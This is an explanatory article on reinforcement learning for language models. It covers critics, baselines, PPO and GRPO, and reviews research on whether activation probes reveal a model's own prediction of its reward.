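# Do reinforcement-tuned language models predict their own reward? Evidence from activation probes

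## Critics, baselines and probes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In rough outline, a language model writes an attempt at a task (a rollout), a grader scores it, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a reward model fitted to human preferences, another language model, or a program that compares the final answer with a known one. Researchers call training with this last kind of grader reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is now the usual way to train a text-predicting model to reason through mathematics or code.

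Classical reinforcement learners often have two parts, a policy and a critic. The policy chooses actions. Here it is the language model itself, which assigns probabilities to next tokens. The critic estimates value, the average reward expected if the current policy continues from a given point, and the training program uses those estimates to improve the policy. Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning without a critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers have mostly stopped using critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one, performed so well.

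Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, can often predict whether its answer will be correct, sometimes before the model has written any of it. So language models without a critic contain something that looks like an estimate of expected reward. This doesn't show that it functions as a critic, since a prediction can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does or how training changes it.

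### The policy gradient

Let x be a prompt, y a response sampled from the policy π, and R(x, y) the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward J. The grader may be an ordinary program with no derivatives to follow, but the gradient of J with respect to the model's weights can still be estimated from samples, because

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely. Training therefore samples responses and, for each one, moves the weights in this direction in proportion to the reward. Williams (1992) introduced this family of methods as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

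The trouble with the plain version is noise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong answer contributes nothing, and a correct answer gets the same push whether the model solves that problem every time or almost never. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), an estimate of the reward the model would normally get on this prompt:

∇J = E[ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The difference R − b, called the advantage, measures how much better this attempt did than expected. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient. The subtracted part equals b(x) times the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x). That sum is the gradient of the total probability of all responses, which is always 1, so the sum is zero.

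The argument takes b outside the sum, which is valid only if b does not vary with the response. Williams stated this condition in 1992, requiring the baseline to be independent of the sampled output given the weights and the input. If the baseline instead equaled the exact reward of each response, every advantage would be zero and the model would never learn anything.

A valid baseline can reduce the variance of a gradient estimate without changing its mean. Suppose a policy with one adjustable parameter succeeds with probability 0.25, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The direction term is then 0.75 on a success and −0.25 on a failure. Without a baseline, the sampled gradient is 0.75 on a success and 0 on a failure, so its mean is 0.1875 and its variance is about 0.105. With a baseline of 0.25, the sampled gradient is 0.5625 on a success and 0.0625 on a failure. The mean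 is still 0.1875, but the variance falls by more than half, to about 0.047.

Williams's theorem does not specify which baseline to use. The standard choice is the value of the prompt, which is the policy's average reward on it. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this baseline as near-optimal for reducing variance. The exact average is unknown, so a training algorithm has to estimate it.

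### PPO: a learned critic

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, estimates value with a trained function V, called the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it using simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In a language model, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The critic learns by minimizing the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target computed from the rewards the policy later received.

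Because the critic gives a number at every token, the training program can follow how the estimate moves. The temporal-difference (TD) error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is any reward received at that step and γ discounts later rewards (γ is often simply 1 for language models). Suppose a critic puts an attempt's chance of success at 0.25 to begin with, at 0.60 after the model finds a useful substitution, and at 0.10 after an algebra slip. With no reward yet, the TD errors for those two stretches are +0.35 and −0.50. The substitution can earn credit and the slip can earn blame within the same attempt.

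PPO computes each token's advantage as a weighted sum of the TD errors from that token onward. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. With λ and γ both at 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline. A smaller λ relies more on the critic's own later estimates (bootstrapping), which usually reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. PPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio (commonly 20 percent) in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

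Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Critic* that when the only reward is final correctness and γ = λ = 1, the training target for this kind of critic is the final reward at every token. A perfect critic would therefore output the probability of success given the text so far. Correctness probes are meant to estimate much the same quantity.

### GRPO: the average of a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use V. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method and gives two reasons for dropping the value model. A PPO critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. And since a reward model usually scores only the last token of a response, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts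 this baseline from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the result to every token in that response.

If two of eight rollouts on a math problem are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct rollouts more likely, including any clumsy or mistaken steps, and every token of the incorrect ones less likely, including the good steps. GRPO has no equivalent of the +0.35 and −0.50 above.

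*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows why subtracting the group mean does no harm, even though it seems to break Williams's rule by including each rollout's own reward in the average. For a correct rollout in the example, the other seven contain one success, so a baseline that left out its own reward would be 1/7 and its advantage would be 6/7. Multiplying that advantage by 7/8 gives 0.75, the same as subtracting the full group mean. The same factor applies to every rollout, so it only rescales the step size.

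Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves. Bay and Yearick describe how, for large groups, this makes GRPO maximize 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. When all eight rollouts get the same mark, the model learns nothing from the problem. At a true success rate of 0.25, that happens in about one group in ten. On Big-Math, a large collection of problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick say it happens in 44 percent of groups of eight.

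The training program computes the baseline of 0.25 outside the network, by averaging the grader's marks after the rollouts have finished. The calculation doesn't use the model's activations. The model never outputs an estimate of its success rate, and GRPO's objective contains no term that would train it to make one. So if a probe finds a prediction of success in a GRPO-trained model, that prediction is not the algorithm's baseline.

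### How common critic-free training is

Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and models from the Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax families among the systems trained with no value network. One important exception is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning used a method with a trained value model, which Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Long agent tasks finish at very different times, and a group of rollouts has to wait for its slowest one, so they used a single rollout per prompt. This left no group to average, so they needed another baseline. A running average of each prompt's last eight rewards did clearly worse than the value model.

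Comparisons between the two approaches have not settled the matter either. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found that PPO, with its learned critic, beat every critic-free baseline on four of five classical control tasks. The exception was CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. However, they formed groups from episodes run in parallel, which lack the shared prompt that makes a language model's rollouts comparable. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally leads when each update uses few rollouts, while GRPO catches up as batches grow. On short math problems, GRPO matched the most lightly bootstrapped PPO at 256 rollouts per update. On long terminal tasks it needed 2,048, the largest batch they tried, and the terminal-task results come from only one training run per setting.

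A model trained by reinforcement learning may or may not have had a critic. Even PPO may leave none inside the policy, because its critic is often a separate network that developers discard after training. Schulman and colleagues also allow the policy and the value function to share parameters. In that case the value error trains the shared layers directly, so it would not be surprising to find a prediction of reward in them.

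### The comparison with dopamine

In actor-critic accounts of the brain, one circuit acts as the critic by estimating value, and dopamine neurons carry the TD error, which trains both the estimate and the choice of action. Recent evidence bears mainly on how the error arises. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes mouse experiments from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. When the team stimulated a class of neurons in the striatum whose activity grows in response to reward-predicting odors, dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then went quiet after a short delay. The delayed inhibition in effect subtracts what just happened from what is happening now, which is close to a TD error, and the same pattern appeared in untrained mice. The evidence for the full actor-critic account is weaker. The team measured facial expressions, and Kauê Costa,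 a psychologist outside the study, told Mesa that showing changed choices would strengthen the claim. The new data also don't rule out a rival model, in which dopamine signals whether an event is causally related to a recent one. Still, the brain account proposes a physical route from the value estimate to learning, while GRPO provides no such route for anything a probe might read.

### Reading a prediction from activations

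For each token it processes, a language model computes a vector at every layer. This vector, called the activation or hidden state, often contains a few thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the probe is predicting a yes-or-no property such as correctness, a logistic function can then convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

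To build a correctness probe, a researcher might ask a model 2,000 questions, record the activation at one layer on the last token of each question, and have a grader mark the answers. The researcher fits the probe on 1,500 of the questions and tests it on the other 500. The held-out test is essential because, if each activation contains 3,000 numbers, a weighted sum of them can fit almost any set of labels for 1,500 training examples, even random ones. If the model attempts each question several times, all attempts at the same question should go in the same set. Otherwise the probe can score well just because the test questions also appear in the training set.

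Choi and colleagues averaged hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, added measures of the model's uncertainty about each token, and fitted a linear regression to the rewards of *other* rollouts on the same prompt. On held-out math prompts with Qwen3-4B, the regression predicted the average score over eight attempts more accurately than a separately trained critic as large as the policy. (They then used such a probe as a training baseline.) A result like this shows that a weighted sum can extract information about success, but not that any later layer of the model does extract it.

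The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The eight rollouts from earlier, two correct and six incorrect, form twelve such pairs. A probe that scores the correct rollout higher in nine of them has an AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration also depends on their values, so about 70 percent of the answers scored at 0.7 should be correct. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but ruin calibration. Li and colleagues trained critics, which were separate value networks and not probes, that ranked attempts well at nine checkpoints but were poorly calibrated. The best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across checkpoints, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Calibration matters for a baseline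 because training subtracts the baseline's value from the reward.

A high AUROC can also come from tracking something simpler than correctness, such as response length. In the same work, the critic gave lower scores to longer responses, even among attempts at one problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43). Probes can use the same kind of shortcut, so it helps to compare them with a trivial rule. When Li and colleagues ranked attempts at the same problem by "shorter is correct", they got an AUROC of 0.583, compared with up to 0.842 for the critic.

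Probing only reads a model's activations, so testing whether the model uses a prediction requires changing them. In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. If a probe has found a direction that correlates with likely success, the experimenter can push the activations the opposite way and see whether the model starts to recheck its work or gives up sooner. In ablation, the experimenter sets chosen activations to zero, such as those of fifty neurons that track expected success, and sees which abilities get worse. Both methods need a control, such as a random vector of the same length for steering or fifty other neurons for ablation, because almost any large enough disturbance makes a language model worse at something.

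### Forecast and verification

A probe that predicts correctness may be forecasting or verifying. A forecast is read before the answer exists. On the last token of "What is 17 × 24?", a probe can detect at most that the model tends to get this sort of question right. Verification happens once an answer or a worked solution is present. After the model has written 408, the activations may reflect whether 408 is the correct product. A forecast from the prompt alone estimates the prompt's value and meets Williams's condition for a baseline. A verification score is closer to an estimate of the reward itself, and subtracting it from the reward of the same response would bias the gradient, as the all-seeing baseline above does.

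A token's position does not always show whether a probe is predicting a result or verifying it. Reasoning models often state a result halfway through and then check it at length, so a probe in the middle of the text may already be verifying.

Li and colleagues measured how a critic's predictions change as a solution unfolds. They cut off 1,024 rollouts at increasing lengths and compared the critic's scores for the unfinished text with the final results. After 256 tokens the AUROC across all problems was already 0.958, mostly because the critic could tell easy problems from hard ones. When they compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC began near chance and reached 0.84 at 4,096 tokens. It was also 0.84 to 0.92 on unfinished text that did not yet contain an answer, so part of the critic's improvement with longer text came from forecasting the result of the particular attempt.

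A forecast based on the question alone cannot distinguish successful from failed rollouts on the same problem. For the problem with eight rollouts, the best such forecast is the model's true success rate, perhaps 0.25. All eight rollouts get the same forecast, so its AUROC within that problem is exactly 0.5.

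## When an internal prediction counts as a critic

By the usual definition, which the course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* follow, a prediction counts as a critic only if it helps to improve the policy. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set a stricter condition in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, in a passage that the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic* reproduce. They also require a critic to bootstrap, or learn from its own later estimates, so a value function that serves only as a baseline doesn't qualify. Language-model researchers often use the word more loosely. Li and colleagues, for example, apply it to PPO's value network even when λ and γ are both 1, which makes the network only a baseline.

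These definitions assume that someone built the critic on purpose. Nobody designed the predictions that probes find in language models, so we can only find out by experiment whether one of them is a critic. The six tests below combine the looser definition of a critic with precautions from research on probing. This combination is new and not an established standard.

1. The prediction beats surface cues such as question length.
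2. It tracks the current policy's own chances, and not only how hard the question is in general.
3. It rises when an attempt goes well and falls when it goes badly.
4. It follows the reward when the reward and the truth part.
5. Changing it changes the model's behavior as a change in expected reward should.
6. Its estimates enter the weight updates.

Tests 1 to 4 concern what a probe can decode, test 5 concerns whether the model uses the decoded prediction, and test 6 concerns whether training uses it. A prediction that passes the first five tests is an online evaluator, a running estimate of expected reward that the model uses while it works. A critic in the strict sense must also pass test 6.

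### Surface cues and question difficulty

Long questions are often hard, so a probe could predict failure just by picking up length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks, against 0.657 for prompt length. As a stricter control, the experimenters also fitted a regression from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation and subtracted the part it explained, which removes any linear trace of length.

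The margin over simple baselines is often smaller. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, predicted success from a small set of neurons in four models on two benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.67. Question length alone reached 0.62, and on the smallest model it did better than the neurons on both benchmarks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on the hidden state beat the best prompt-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise. The same paper gives a reason to expect a small margin. A model decides whether to refuse a question, so its late activations must encode that decision, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on whether the answer matches the world.

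Test 2 is harder to pass because value depends on the policy. A problem that most people can't solve may be easy for one model and impossible for another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same activations, taken before the model had written anything, to predict both how hard humans find a problem and how often the model solves it. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved more problems, and the success probe's predictions agreed less with human difficulty, as expected if the probe tracks the model. But the probe also predicted the model's success less accurately, with its rank correlation falling from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

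Another check is to predict one model's success from a different model's activations. If this works as well as using the model's own activations, the probe may be detecting something about the question that any competent model would represent. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested this with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Across whole test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models agreed about 75 to 80 percent of the time on which questions they got right, so predicting one model's success mostly meant predicting the other's too. On the questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations did better by about 5 percent for factual recall but still gave no advantage for mathematics. The mathematics result matters because most of the evidence on models tuned by reinforcement learning comes from mathematics.

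A probe can have a high overall AUROC even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a large test set 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and a probe detects only which half a question belongs to. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the correct attempt comes from an easy question with probability 0.9, and the incorrect one comes from a hard question with probability 0.9. The probe therefore ranks the pair correctly with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18, both attempts come from the same half and tie, which counts as half a success. The overall AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but the AUROC for attempts at the same question is 0.50 because the probe gives them all the same score.

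Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between,

where λ (unrelated to the λ in PPO) is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. Many experiments sample one attempt per problem. In that case λ is zero, and the pooled score contains no comparison between attempts at the same problem.

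Bulut then measured how well difficulty alone predicts success. For each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, he predicted the result from the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This method reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the activations or the text. Published AUROCs for probes of internal states range from 0.79 to 0.95. He also rebuilt one published experiment, which probed a reasoning model after the first four tokens of its answer. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. On 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the same probe scored 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, no better than chance. A probe that he trained specifically for this comparison did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens, but most of that signal came from three of the 22 problems.

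A difficulty reading can still be useful, since no forecast made from the question alone can beat chance at distinguishing better from worse attempts at the same question. The probe in the worked example could pass tests 1 and 2, but it fails test 3 because its prediction never changes during an attempt.

### Following the attempt and the reward

To check whether a prediction follows an attempt, an experimenter can cut the attempt at several points, sample continuations from each, and count how many succeed. This estimates value directly from its definition, but it takes many samples. Bulut notes that with only four continuations, a state with a true success rate of 0.5 will show three or more successes 31 percent of the time. Samples this small would produce apparent breakthroughs in attempts where nothing had changed.

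An easier test compares attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports such a comparison for Ouro-RLTT, a model tuned by reinforcement learning that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, only from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On a synthetic logic task, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. On a further 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with token confidence predicted correctness about as well as the probe. But in 73 held-out pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time, which the question's difficulty can't explain. It is unresolved whether the result holds for grade-school math problems or a second version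 of the model. A separate language model that read only the visible text did about as well as the probe, which means that much of the information was already in the text.

In most of these experiments, reward and correctness are the same, so test 4 can't be run. They would differ if a grader gave a reward of 1 only for correct answers inside a box. When the model is about to give a correct answer without the box, an estimate of correctness should stay high and an estimate of reward should drop.

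When rewards are assigned at random, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so a probe that still told them apart would be tracking correctness rather than the reward of that training run. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on such rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. In the best of sixteen runs, one checkpoint's accuracy rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, although the mean gain was only 4.5 points.

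### Why a good policy need not represent value

The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't require a model that chooses well to predict how well it is doing. Kang notes in the lecture slides *Policy Gradient Methods* that a parameterized policy can select actions without consulting a value function, even if a value function helped to train it.

The clearest case comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied as well as for earning reward. A temperature τ sets the weight on variety. Nachum and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the relation between values and the optimal policy in this setting. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional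 to exp(Q/τ), so

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ, where V(s) = τ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ).

Here V is a "soft" value, which includes the bonus for variety. If τ = 0.1 and two actions have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.8, the first is e times as likely as the second, so the policy chooses them about 73% and 27% of the time. Q-values of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same split, because only the difference between the Q-values affects the choice. The soft value, however, is about 0.93 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

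Even a policy that takes later tokens into account doesn't determine the absolute level of expected reward. If the grader added 0.7 to the reward for every possible answer to a prompt, the optimal policy would stay the same at every token. GRPO's updates would also stay the same, because subtracting the group mean cancels the added constant. A model can therefore learn to prefer good answers to bad ones without representing how much reward to expect.

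Xu and colleagues use the same identity to suggest the opposite, that a capable policy may implicitly encode value. They offer it as motivation, not proof. V in the identity is the optimal soft value, whereas they probe for the current policy's success rate, and real language models are not soft-optimal. Their conjecture could still be right for a different reason. An estimate of success may be useful to compute, because a model that can tell an attempt is failing could go back and check a step or try another method.

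### Hidden states that encode value gradients

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, make this argument precise for recurrent policies, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next while controlling a physical system. Along an optimal path, the best action depends on the gradient of the value function, called the co-state, which is how much the expected cost would change if the system were in a slightly different state. The co-state's rate of change is an affine function of the co-state (a matrix times the co-state, plus a term that doesn't depend on it), even when the controlled system is nonlinear. Several modern recurrent networks update their hidden states in the same form. Leeftink and colleagues prove that if such a network observes the full state and the cost of control is quadratic, some choice of weights and starting point makes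 its hidden state an exact linear function of the co-state.

That proof shows what such a network can represent. To find out what training produces, the team used PPO to train six kinds of recurrent network to bring an oscillating system to rest. They tried to decode the co-state from the hidden state with a linear regression. Some of the co-state would be decodable from any network that only tracked the system, so they set a ceiling using a linear regression from the true state. It explained 87 percent of the variance in the co-state. With reward as the only goal, S6, whose update depends on the current input, was the one network that clearly exceeded its ceiling, at 91 percent. The others were close to the ceiling or, for the LSTM, well below it.

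The team then added a training term that pulled the hidden state toward the gradient of PPO's critic. Five of the six networks now exceeded the ceiling, including the GRU, which rose from 87 to 95 percent. The term also improved performance on two simulated humanoid robots for all three network types tested, though only marginally for S6. So information about value was useful to these policies, but they usually didn't learn it from training on reward, even with a critic running alongside.

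The result transfers only partly to language models, because text changes by whole tokens, whereas the positions and voltages of a physical system can change by small amounts. Adding a constant to V also leaves its gradient unchanged, so the gradient doesn't contain the level of expected reward. Even a policy with a perfect co-state might therefore have nothing that a correctness probe could read as a probability of success.

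### Why decoding does not show use

If theory doesn't settle whether a model represents value, a probe can test for it, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to the method itself. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's accuracy depends only on what is in the activations, not on the model's output.

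Earlier research on grammar shows that a probe can score well on a property whether or not the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing an easily decoded property sometimes did little damage. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's activations, the model improved on sentences that tested agreement, which indicates that it used the information the probe had decoded.

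Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, question an even weaker inference, that if a linear probe can find a property, the property must be part of how the network organizes its information. They passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random transformation and fed the result into a network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly, even when the network was untrained. This is possible because a linear combination of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

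To separate trained structure from this effect, they propose predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of the variation in the activations it explains. The property explained over 99 percent in a network trained with strong weight decay and about 20 percent in the untrained one. They also check whether the property lines up with the directions in which the activations vary most, and whether a probe still works under new conditions.

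Apart from the simulation, they applied these checks only to vision models. The first would be a strict standard for a value estimate, since one number can account for only a small share of activations that also encode a whole text. A simpler precaution is to fit the same correctness probe to an untrained copy of the language model. None of these checks changes the activations during a run, so none can show whether test 5 is met.

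Test 5 also needs a prediction about which behavior should change. The soft-optimal identity implies that raising the estimate equally for every next token should not change which token the model chooses. It should change behavior where the model compares the estimate with something fixed, as when it decides whether to stop, recheck or decline to answer. Steering a model's confidence to see whether it abstains more often is therefore close to the right experiment. Xu and colleagues found that zeroing out neurons that track value made a model much worse at reasoning, but this is weaker evidence, because losing any component that reasoning depends on would do the same. Kirin tried steering along directions derived from probes, and also gave extra computation to questions that the probe marked as hard, but no attempt improved the model's answers. The model may still use the signal, but these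 results don't pass test 5.

### Weight updates under GRPO

An internal estimate fails test 6 under GRPO because the advantages depend only on the grader's marks. PPO's value network passes. A probe can also pass if a researcher connects it to the training program, as Choi and colleagues did when they used one as a baseline. In that case, the researcher has built the critic from information in the model.

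An internal estimate can still affect training indirectly, by changing which rollouts the model samples. Suppose a low estimate of success makes the model more likely to recheck its work, and rechecking catches errors. Rollouts with rechecking will then earn a reward more often, and GRPO will make them more likely. The gradient of log π flows back through every activation that influenced the tokens, so training can strengthen the link between the estimate and the rechecking, and may make the estimate more accurate. But GRPO never uses the estimate to score a rollout. It reinforces the rechecking because the grader accepted the final answer.

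Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for changes of this kind. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, such as the activity of an internal feature, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term covers selection, in which responses with more of the trait become more or less common. The second covers changes in the trait score of the same response, which can happen when training alters the activations. If half of all responses contain the feature, and an update makes each of them 10 percent more likely and each of the others 10 percent less likely, the covariance is 0.05 and the share with the feature rises from 50 to 55 percent.

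Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models trained with GRPO. In one experiment, they gave a model arithmetic questions with hints that were sometimes wrong, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model during training, even though agreement with the hint was not part of the reward. When they followed internal features, they trained only the layers above the one they measured, which keeps the second term at zero.

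The selection term requires only a correlation with reward, so a feature that predicts success could become more common during training because it tends to appear in responses that earn reward, even if it has no effect on what the model writes. A stronger success signal after reinforcement learning alone therefore does not show that the model used the signal or that the training process used it.

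## Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made an early forecast of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added a value head, a small extra output read at the last token of the question, to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters, and trained it to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer. They sampled 30 answers to label each question. If 20 were correct, the training data got 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know", which pushes the output toward 2/3. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 2/3 is also the prompt's value as estimated from 30 rollouts. The head was therefore trained toward the same kind of target as a critic, although nobody used its output to train the policy.

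The team trained the largest model's head only on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The head reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its predictions also changed with context. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of success rose from 18 to 78 percent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

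However, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, so their result shows only that a language model can learn to forecast its own success. To show that the forecast was already in the model's activations, they would have needed to train a probe on an unchanged model.

### A direction for factual questions

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe there is. They recorded the activation h at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and averaged the activations separately for questions it got right (μ₊) and wrong (μ₋). The correctness direction is the difference between the two averages, and a new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ:

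w = μ₊ − μ₋, score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction would be (2, 0), and a question at (2.5, 4) would score +0.5 regardless of its second number.

The team built the direction from TriviaQA in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested it on other subjects. Its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on held-out trivia, 0.73 to 0.88 on naming a city's country, 0.68 to 0.83 on birth years and 0.78 to 0.86 on plain arithmetic such as 531 times 955. The AUROC was lower on Olympic medals, at 0.59 to 0.77.

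As a text-only baseline, Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on embeddings of the questions from a separate OpenAI model, which had no access to the model under test. On TriviaQA, the stronger of these classifiers beat the direction for all six models, so the trivia score alone is no evidence that the activations carry information beyond the question's text. The evidence comes from transfer to arithmetic, where the direction still worked but the embedding classifiers trained on trivia were near chance or below it.

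### The failure on word problems

On GSM8K, the trivia direction scored only 0.50 to 0.60. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning have separate correctness directions. A direction they built from GSM8K itself classified questions with 65 to 67 percent accuracy, against about 50 percent for the trivia direction, so the activations did contain some usable signal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about activations that represent answers, describing correctness as a set of independent, task-specific directions.

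The prompt is another possible explanation. Its three sample problems showed only a boxed number as the answer, so the models learned to answer multi-step problems without writing out the steps. They got only 11 to 44 percent right. Forecasts made under those conditions are weak evidence of how well success can be predicted when a model can reason through a problem.

This can't be the full explanation, because Kadavath and colleagues included worked reasoning in their GSM8K prompt and their trivia-trained forecast still scored only 0.624. Adding arithmetic, code and a word-guessing task to the training data raised the score to 0.752, even though the data contained no GSM8K problems. A forecast for mathematics seems to need training on something closer to mathematics than trivia is.

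### Human difficulty and the model's own success

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* trains linear probes on activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the model's. The researchers fitted one probe for each combination of layer and token position, picked the best on validation problems, and scored it once on test problems.

The labels came from sampling 50 rollouts per problem from small Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B. The share of correct rollouts estimates the model's success rate on the problem. Another label was yes or no, depending on whether the most common of five answers was correct.

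Their central comparison used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students. Each problem has a human difficulty rating, estimated from students' results much as chess ratings are estimated from games. The same problems also have model success rates, so the probes can be compared directly. The figures below are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the prediction puts the problems in exactly the right order.

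| Predictor | Human difficulty | Success rate, Qwen2.5-Math | Success rate, GPT-OSS-20B at low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.83–0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.40 |
| Word frequencies | 0.72–0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Question length | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.24 / 0.19 |

The activations generally beat the text baselines by a modest margin, so the forecasts pass test 1 here. A model that only counts words, giving rare ones more weight, already predicts human difficulty at 0.72 or better. On code, the activations can lose their advantage. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the probe.

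Models may represent human difficulty better than their own chances of success. The earlier paper *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) reported a similar pattern. Its probes of 60 models reached 0.88 for human ratings of AMC problems but only 0.58 for GSM8K ratings based on how other language models had performed. However, it used different problems for the two ratings, and the GSM8K ratings described models in general rather than the model being probed. The AMC comparison avoids both flaws.

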